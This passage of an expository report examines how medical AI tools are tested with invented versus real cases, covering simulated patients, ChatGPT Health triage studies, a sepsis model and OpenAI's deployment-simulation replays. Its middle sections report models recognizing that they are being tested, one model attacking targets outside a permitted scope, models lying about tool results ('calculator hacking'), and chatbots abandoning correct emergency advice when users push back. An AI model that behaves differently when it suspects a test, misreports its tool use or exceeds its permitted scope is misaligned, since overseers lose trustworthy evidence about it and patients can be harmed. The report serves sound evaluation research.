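The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. They chose the best action 57.3% of the time, about as often as the chatbots did alone (56.3%). Adding a simulated patient therefore did not lower performance on that measure, and a developer would have had no warning of what happened with real people.

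Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people did badly on. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only two or three points better on average, and the uncertainty was about as large as that difference. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the best action or none did.

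A more elaborate simulation can find failures that one with cooperative users misses. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) tested three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. Local experts studied samples of real conversations and asked for changes to the simulated users until these seemed representative. The team had to specify that the simulated users should resist, because by default they are unrealistically cooperative.

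These chatbots usually recognized an emergency at first but backed down when the user made light of it without adding any medical information. One agreed that a baby's reduced movement at 32 weeks of pregnancy "can be normal" after the mother suggested that babies sleep a lot. This failure is dangerous, and it is useful to know about before release. Its rate in use depends on how often real users talk this way, which can't be learned from conversations designed to include such talk. Some members of the team work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, so they have an interest in showing that it finds problems.

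### Simulated readers of discharge summaries

A hospital might also use simulated patients to check whether people will understand its paperwork. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, using four real discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. They recruited 99 people online, each of whom read three of the summaries and answered questions such as whether they knew their diagnosis and the names of all their medications. Four language models answered the same questions while playing people of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and levels of education.

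The simulated readers tended to overestimate how easy information was to find. On three of the summaries, the readers played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always said that basic facts were there. When human readers answered the same questions, 54% to 87% said that the summary did not provide the fact or that they did not know. A hospital that relied on the simulation could have sent patients home with instructions they couldn't use.

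Ma and colleagues note, however, that key information in these summaries was sometimes absent or ambiguous, so human readers who answered "not provided" may have been right. The study measured whether simulated and human readers agreed, but not which of them read the summary correctly.

Some models did much worse than others. On the questions about whether a fact was there, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same most common answer as the human readers 83% of the time, compared with 24% for Sonnet 4.5.

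Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake about how readers felt. When it played people with little education, it rated the summaries less clear than such people did. For three of the four summaries, the most common rating from human readers without a college degree was "very clear". Sonnet seems to have exaggerated the link between education and difficulty. Having the models write out their reasoning first didn't restore the range of human opinion. On one summary, 23% of the human answers about clarity and difficulty were among the less favorable options, which the two models tested this way never chose.

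The largest disagreement in the study may come from how the researchers counted answers. They asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor and let human readers tick several. Sonnet always answered "all of the above", while the human answers were split among fever (34%), chest pain (33%) and shortness of breath (32%). Each tick counted as one vote, so the human answers would show this even split if nearly all the readers had ticked all three symptoms and therefore agreed with Sonnet.

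Everyone read the same text, so apart from such differences in format, the gap must come from the simulated readers. However, the human readers were not patients, and only one of the 99 was 65 or older. People who have just left intensive care would probably find the summaries harder to understand, which would make an optimistic simulation even more misleading.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

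Tests on invented cases can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, and critics say this happened to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. A month later, a team at Mount Sinai published the first independent test of its safety. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers ran each scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 interactions, varying details such as the patient's race, whether the patient lacked insurance, and whether a companion played down the symptoms.

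ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies such as a stroke, but it recommended less urgent care than the physicians did in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care (52%, according to Pulse Today). Pulse Today also reports that the system was right about only 35% of non-urgent cases, because it often sent people to a doctor unnecessarily.

According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use because it judged a single response, whereas people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. The test instructions required the system to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally ask a question first.

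*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the data behind the 52% under-triage rate. Only four of the 60 scenarios had D as the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each scenario had 16 versions, which produced 64 answers, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. The system under-triaged 28 of the 32 asthma cases (88%) and 5 of the 32 diabetes cases (16%). Adding two stroke scenarios that the system always got right would have lowered the overall rate from 52% to 34%.

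The team then gave the original scenarios to six other models in four formats. Some prompts kept the original wording, and others restated the same facts in the style of a patient's message. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 16.7% |
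| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 20.8% |

The 50% figure makes the models' free-text advice look worse than it was. For the diabetes case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The two language models that graded the answers had instructions to score only the main recommendation, and they usually graded it C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) because the scale has no letter for "today". Every free-text answer to the rewritten emergencies that scored below D got a C.

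Requiring models to answer with a letter can also create failures. In another experiment with a different asthma case, three models chose emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but each recommended it in all 25 when they could answer freely. The team argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but has since dropped that claim. Across all 60 original scenarios, the models were slightly less accurate with patient-style messages and free-text answers (78.7%) than with the original format (81.8%).

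The answer key is also open to dispute. The asthma patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a physician on the team did not agree that the patient needed the emergency department. Even judging the urgency of written advice can be difficult. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), two researchers coded 240 recommendations using the same definitions, and their weighted agreement was 82.6%. The chatbots in that test, which used invented psychiatric messages, showed the opposite tendency. They recognized most emergencies and often recommended more urgent care than necessary.

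These criticisms make the 52% unusable as a failure rate for ordinary users, but they don't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product itself. Their free-text format also stopped after one reply, although in 60% of the replies the urgency depended on something the patient still had to check or report. OpenAI's defense depends on users supplying that information. In the Oxford conversations, nine of 30 participants started with an incomplete description and never added to it, and the simulated users on WhatsApp led chatbots to abandon correct advice by continuing the conversation. Follow-up questions could make ChatGPT Health safer or less safe than the test suggested.

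Reports of harm in actual use don't show whether tests on invented cases predict failures with real patients either. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by a Florida man who alleges that he nearly died after a blood clot in his lung because ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment. The courts have not established whether such claims are true. OpenAI says about 40 million people a day seek health information from ChatGPT, so a handful of lawsuits would not give a failure rate even if every allegation were true.

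The 52% figure would have had much the same weaknesses if the asthma patients had been real but still reduced to a paragraph and scored with the same four letters.

### Symptom checkers on vignettes and on real cases

Symptom checkers, most of which ask a fixed series of questions and recommend how soon to seek care, have a longer record of such tests. In 2015 Hannah Semigran and colleagues tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes, split equally among emergencies, problems that needed a non-urgent visit and problems people could treat themselves. The programs gave the right advice for 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-urgent cases and 33% of the self-care cases, and 57% overall.

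The overall figure depends on the mix of users. If 5% of users had emergencies, 35% needed a non-urgent visit and 60% could look after themselves, the same programs would be right only about 43% of the time, mostly because they would send too many people to a doctor. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* concludes from more than a decade of such studies that the results depend strongly on the mix of cases and the design of the test.

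Later researchers reused the 45 vignettes to test language models. *Computer-assisted diagnosis* lists all of them and describes its adaptations for ChatGPT. The vignettes had been public for years by then, so a model's training data might have included the answers. A symptom checker with fixed rules doesn't have this advantage unless its designers wrote the rules with the vignettes in mind.

In 2024, Marvin Kopka and colleagues in Berlin made the most direct comparison. They turned descriptions that patients had posted online when asking for medical advice into a new set of vignettes, and tested symptom checkers, language models and ordinary people on these and on the standard vignettes written by clinicians. All three groups gave more accurate and safer advice on the cases from real patients, and their errors were more often on the side of caution. The ranking of the best-performing tools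 also changed. However, the two sets described different illnesses, so the difference in wording may not fully explain the results. Nobody had examined the patients either, so the answer key was based on what they had chosen to write.

The right answer is also hard to establish in studies of real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, included four primary care studies published between 2018 and 2024. All four tested programs with fixed rules or decision trees, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. Three compared the program's advice with a nurse's or physician's assessment, and the fourth examined what care patients used in the following 48 hours.

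The Dutch study had 4,456 participants, but the reviewers could judge safety for only 126 of them, less than 3%. They compared the app's advice with a nurse's assessment by telephone, which people who called the clinic were probably the most likely to have. If the app wrongly told someone to stay at home and they did, the error might therefore never appear in the results. A vignette avoids this problem because the tester knows the right answer whatever the patient does next. Tests with real patients may give a better picture of ordinary use but still miss the failures that matter most.

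### A sepsis model built on real records

A tool developed on only real patient records can still fail in a new hospital. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company developed it on real records from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

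In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was between half and three-fifths smaller than Epic had reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

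Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC.

Much of the gap may come from timing. Wong and colleagues counted only scores produced before sepsis began, since a later warning is of little use. When they also counted scores from the first three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range that Epic had reported. By then doctors may already have started treatment, and the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could score well partly because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Even a test on real patients can therefore overstate how useful a model's warnings are if it counts scores produced after sepsis begins.

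The loss was much larger than in most comparisons between real and synthetic training data. In the studies by Yoon's team and the Andalusian team, models trained on synthetic records had an AUC about 0.01 to 0.03 lower than models trained on real ones. Unlike the sepsis comparison, those studies used the same source of patients and the same definition of the outcome for both models.

A fair assessment of invented patients would therefore compare how much performance two similar tools lose at a new hospital, one developed on invented cases and the other on real cases from a different hospital. Nobody made that comparison for Watson. Memorial Sloan Kettering is a specialist cancer center, so its treatment choices might have suited a Florida community hospital badly even if they had all been based on real patients.

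## Replaying real conversations to forecast behavior after release

Invented cases have another weakness, which better statistics would not fix. An AI model may recognize that a case is probably a test and act differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, could make a result look too good or too bad. The model may follow the rules more carefully than it would with a real patient, or it may take a risk that it would avoid if someone could get hurt.

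OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some behavioral tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, describes two cases. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not strong evidence about the model, partly for this reason and partly because it had little time. The UK AI Security Institute did see misbehavior in a simulated hacking exercise, where Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope. But Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how far this suspicion influenced the attacks.

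Even when synthetic charts fool physicians, as those made by Park and colleagues did, the instructions around the charts or the required answer format can reveal to a model that it is being tested.

### How easily a model recognizes a test

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured evaluation awareness for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared traditional tests, live conversations with GPT-5.2, and replays in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real users' messages. They used three measures:

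| Measure | Traditional tests | Replayed conversations | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, asked directly, labels the conversation a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning mentions grading or monitoring | 0.84% to 76.0% | Within 2.6 times the live rate | 0.12% |

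*An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The traditional tests in the second row are all of this kind. The 5.1% comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study.*

The first measure shows what a model can detect when asked, which is more than it mentions unprompted. The other two count only the suspicions the model writes down, so they could miss some.

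Tests built from real material can also be recognizable. SWE-Bench, one of the traditional tests, consists of real software problems, yet the detector identified it as a test nearly every time. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A real discharge note followed by a multiple-choice question might be just as easy to recognize. None of the tests was medical, though, so the rates for clinical cases could differ.

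### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation means replaying real past conversations with a new model before release to forecast its failure rates. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a tax form. The replay might keep everything up to the third question, delete GPT-5.2's answer, and have GPT-5.4 answer instead. The full method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep the conversation up to each message and delete the rest.
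2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each reply. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior becomes the forecast, which the researchers freeze.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's live replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

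Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. They left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

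A replay keeps real users' messages as written, so details they forgot to mention stay missing. This matters a lot, since simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did far better than real people. But the replay stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the user would have understood the advice or persuaded the model to change it. The team reports that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

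In the final comparison, the same grader labels the replayed and live replies, so a close match shows only that the method can forecast what the grader will flag. If the grader misses half of all invented facts in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehavior will become more or less common. The team compared the replays with OpenAI's existing safety test, a collection of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers nine kinds of harmful content, so the three changes of model gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%).

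Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test showed no change even when the live rate moved. This is a weakness of the test, but it accounts for much of the gap between the difficult prompts and the replays. Without extremism, the replays would have been right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Across changes of every size, the replays would have been right in 17 of 24 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

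The difficult prompts also came from real users, so the study compared ordinary real conversations with difficult real ones. It provides little direct evidence about how well synthetic tests forecast behavior. It does suggest that real conversations are a poor basis for a forecast if the tester has picked out the hardest ones.

Forecasting the actual rate of misbehavior is more ambitious. Across 60 forecasts, one for each combination of misbehavior and new model, predicted rates and rates after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as one from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5.

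The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than 100 times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replays and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues predicted that the replays would be more accurate than this assumption of no change, but overall they were not. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but their average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change is always wrong by at least that factor in such cases, and a developer doesn't know before release which cases they will be.

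The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
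| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, which means misreporting or inventing their results. The rate tripled, and the replays predicted this almost exactly, which nobody could have done from GPT-5.2's record. The replays did worse on the two categories closest to mental health care, emotional dependence and reinforced delusions. They predicted a small fall in both, but both rose.

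The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, but the team did not finish them before the release. It registered a first set in March 2026, improved its software after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. It then found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, including a rate of fabricated facts listed as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The corrections made the replays look worse relative to both alternative methods. The replays still forecast rates better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the team says this result no longer counts as confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

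### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for information. This is deceptive because a user may believe the model looked something up. OpenAI has also listed the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited a simulated release of that model, they found the behavior, so a replay could have warned OpenAI in advance. This is encouraging, since nobody had thought to test for it. But calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior the team knew of in that period, and it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find others.

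The replays forecast its rate badly, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 when the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They also predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay of this kind would match the live rate, because the model and the conversations are the same. Any difference must come from the replay environment, for example from software that works differently or a web search that returns different results. The total error then splits into two factors:

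$$\frac{\text{live rate}}{\text{forecast}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{live rate}}{\text{replay of own conversations}}}_{\text{replay environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{replay of own conversations}}{\text{forecast}}}_{\text{change in conversations}}$$

This is a version of the earlier split between case mix and behavior, but here the researchers could measure both parts. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay environment's flaws must account for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that these flaws came mainly from a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since fixed that difference.

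The mix of conversations still matters. Rates often changed more from week to week with the same model than when a new model replaced it. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

Replaying the old model also offers a way to correct a forecast. If the environment distorts both models' rates equally, a tester can ignore the absolute numbers and look only at the change from one replay to the other:

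$$\text{corrected forecast} = \text{old model's live rate} \times \frac{\text{new model's replay rate}}{\text{old model's replay rate}}$$

For harassment, the replay rates were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's live rate was 56.0. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is about 54, much closer to its live rate of 63.4 than the original 36.5. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the live rate was 110. The correction can fail this way because the environment does not always distort both models' rates equally.

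OpenAI now bases its predictions on comparisons between replays. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that rates in replays of the previous model, GPT-5.5, differed from its live rates by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behavior. The replays of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, showed no calculator hacking. That is only mildly reassuring, because the replays of GPT-5.4 had shown hardly any either. OpenAI also says it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much in the meantime, so those forecasts are not useful as evidence.

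### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models, which people used for free in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each new model. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

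*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehavior. Misbehavior rates on WildChat and in live use had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but not to judge whether a rate is acceptable.

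The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to using tools and completing long tasks. WildChat has few examples of such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. A hospital that replayed health questions from the public might learn something about a chatbot for patients but very little about an assistant that works through charts and orders tests.

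A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders also usually can't see it. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behavior only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

The same study contains a rare comparison with a fully synthetic test. The researchers replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to classify which replies were misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of the models with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a model generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. For the 11 models in both sets, 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

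This fits the earlier evidence that synthetic tests can rank models well. However, the researchers did not check either ranking against live use, which they could not observe for other companies' models. Newer models also tended to do better on both tests, which could make the rankings similar even if the tests measure quite different things. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up, as well as the rare and dangerous ones it was built to find.

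### Simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model also takes actions. A coding assistant may read files, change them and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. The tester can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. But if the model tries to read a file and gets nothing back, the replay no longer resembles real work.

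Williams and colleagues had a second model play the part of the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, and gave the second model four aids:

- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Another model then compared the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all four. If the two versions were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%.

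Later results were slightly worse, with the judge choosing the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The judge in those tests was a newer model, so it may have been better at noticing flaws. The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been right about the direction of change. In the simulation, the model took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff began using the model.

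For Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 staff tasks. The monitor flagged 34 replies for seriously unwanted actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Replays can therefore be easier to recognize than they were for GPT-5.2.

Part of that gap may reflect a difference between models, because other models produced the original traffic and Astra may voice suspicion more often in any setting. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags, close to the 53% reduction on the full set. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though Astra could still have been suspicious without saying so.

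### What a replay of patient records would need

None of these studies replayed patient records, but a hospital that uses an AI assistant to summarize charts at discharge could do so when its vendor offers a new version. The hospital could have the new version answer last month's requests for summaries and count how often the summaries leave out critical information, such as an allergy.

A replay would need each chart exactly as it stood when the doctor made the request. Today's chart also contains later test results and diagnoses, which would give the new version information that wasn't available at the time. The sepsis model had a similar advantage when its score counted predictions made after treatment might have started. OpenAI's coding replays avoided this problem by restoring old copies of the code, but many hospitals may not be able to restore a chart to a particular minute.

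An assistant that orders tests or looks up results would also need a simulated record system, so that it couldn't change a real patient's chart. The simulation would have to be convincing in small details. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply says that tool errors and unexpected file changes make a model suspect a test. A laboratory system that returns nothing and the blanks left by de-identification might have the same effect, although a hospital that ran the replay inside its own secure systems might be able to leave the real names in.

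Grading would take more work than it did for ChatGPT. A grading model can often identify a harassing reply from the conversation alone, but checking whether a summary left out an important allergy requires the whole chart, and sometimes facts that nobody wrote down. Clinicians would have to check the grader's work on a sample of summaries, including some it had marked safe.

Before relying on a forecast, the hospital should replay the version it already uses. If that version leaves out an allergy in 0.30% of live summaries but 0.45% of replayed ones, the replay environment is inflating the rate by half, perhaps because the restored charts lack a warning banner shown on the live screen. The hospital could add the banner to the replayed charts or, with less confidence, scale down its forecast for the new version. This check requires no new model, and it would have exposed the problem with calculator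 hacking.

A single hospital would also have far fewer cases than OpenAI, which says that even its own method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If the new version makes a fatal error in one summary out of 10,000, a replay of 20,000 requests would contain two such errors on average, with a 14% chance of containing none. The hospital can test for errors the replay might miss by inventing patients with the rare combination that causes them, then use the replay to estimate how often such patients occur.

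A hospital buying its first assistant has no past requests to replay. It could borrow another hospital's, but performance drops between real institutions, so the results can be misleading. It could also start with a silent trial, in which the assistant runs on current patients' data but no one acts on its output.

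## Checking synthetic results against a small real sample

A hospital that can't test an AI system on thousands of real records may still be able to have clinicians check its output on a few hundred. A sample that size is often enough to show that a synthetic test is badly wrong, and it can be used to correct some kinds of error in the synthetic results, but it is too small to show that a dangerous failure is very rare.

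### How many real records a claim needs

Suppose clinicians check an assistant's summaries of $n$ real notes and find no dangerous omissions. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the assistant fails on a share $p$ of notes, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

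The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications, or when they had not yet had a disaster in their own practice.

| Real records checked, with no failures | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
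|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 records. A stricter version of the rule, which the statistician Martin Bland explains in a University of York note, uses 2.5% instead of 5%. That raises the limit to about 3.7/$n$ and the number of records to about 3,700.

Even a good system will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 records. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/$n$, so the hospital would need about 4,700 records to make the same claim. At ten minutes per record, 3,000 records already take 500 hours of clinicians' time.

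The rule also assumes the records are a random sample and failures are independent. If 3,000 notes describe only 100 patients, an assistant that overlooks one patient's allergy may overlook it in all 30 of that patient's notes, so the sample contains much less information than 3,000 independent notes would. The rule further assumes clinicians notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises from 3/$n$ to 3.75/$n$.

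Small samples are much better at showing that a vendor's claim is wrong than at confirming that it is right. Suppose a vendor reports a failure rate of 0.2% on synthetic notes, but the true rate at the hospital is 4%. In 100 real notes, the hospital has a 91% chance of finding at least two failures. If the vendor's figure were right, that chance would be about 2%.

Common failures are fairly easy to measure. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used an AI adviser and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%). That is precise enough for a clinic to conclude that the adviser needs improvement, though a sample of this size could not show that fatal errors occur in fewer than one record in 1,000.

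### Correcting an automatic grader

Hospitals can check many more notes if a language model does most of the grading, but the grader will make mistakes. Suppose the grader checks an assistant's summaries of 10,000 real notes and flags dangerous errors in 4.0% of the summaries. The hospital then draws another 400 notes at random from the same source and has both the grader and clinicians check the assistant's summaries of them. The grader flags 4.5%, while the clinicians find dangerous errors in 6.5%. The grader's rate on these notes is 2.0 percentage points too low, so the hospital adds 2.0 points to the original 4.0%, for a corrected estimate of 6.0%.

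This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that combines a small set of trusted measurements with many predictions from a model. For a failure rate, the formula is

$$\hat{\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j)}_{\text{grader's rate on the large sample}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)}_{\text{correction from the small sample}}$$

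Here $f$ is the grader's verdict on a note (1 for an error, 0 for none), $Y_i$ is the clinicians' verdict on note $i$, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 400.

The hospital could report the clinicians' 6.5%, but that figure is less precise than the corrected estimate. The grader flagged a larger share of the 400 notes than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 were slightly worse than average by chance, and the formula adjusts for this. The formula adds more precision when the grader and the clinicians disagree less often. If the grader misses 10 of the 26 errors that clinicians find and flags two summaries that they consider safe, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 for the clinicians' figure alone. Clinicians would have to read nearly 800 notes to get the same precision without the grader.

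The uncorrected estimate of 4.0% has the smallest margin of error, 0.4 points, but its range of 3.6% to 4.4% doesn't include the corrected estimate. Grading another 90,000 notes automatically would narrow the range further but wouldn't move it closer to the true rate.

The method from Angelopoulos and colleagues makes no assumptions about how the grader works, so a hospital can use a commercial model whose design is secret. But according to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), both samples must be independent random draws from the same population, and the grader must be independent of the data. If clinicians pick 400 interesting notes, or the hospital takes them all from one ward, the correction may not apply to the other 10,000. If the hospital rewrites the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes on the 400 notes, the grader will look better than it is. A hospital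 that has to train its grader on the same small sample can use the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains the grader on part of the sample, checks it on the rest and then rotates the parts.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If the grader in the example missed 20 of the 26 errors and wrongly flagged 12 safe summaries, it would still flag 4.5% of the notes, and the corrected estimate would still be 6.0%. But the margin of error would be 2.8 points, wider than with no grader at all. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a number, $\lambda$, that controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

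$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = 6.5\% + \lambda\,(4.0\% - 4.5\%)$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The data determine the best value. For the poor grader it is about 0.27, which gives an estimate of 6.4% with a margin slightly below 2.4 points.

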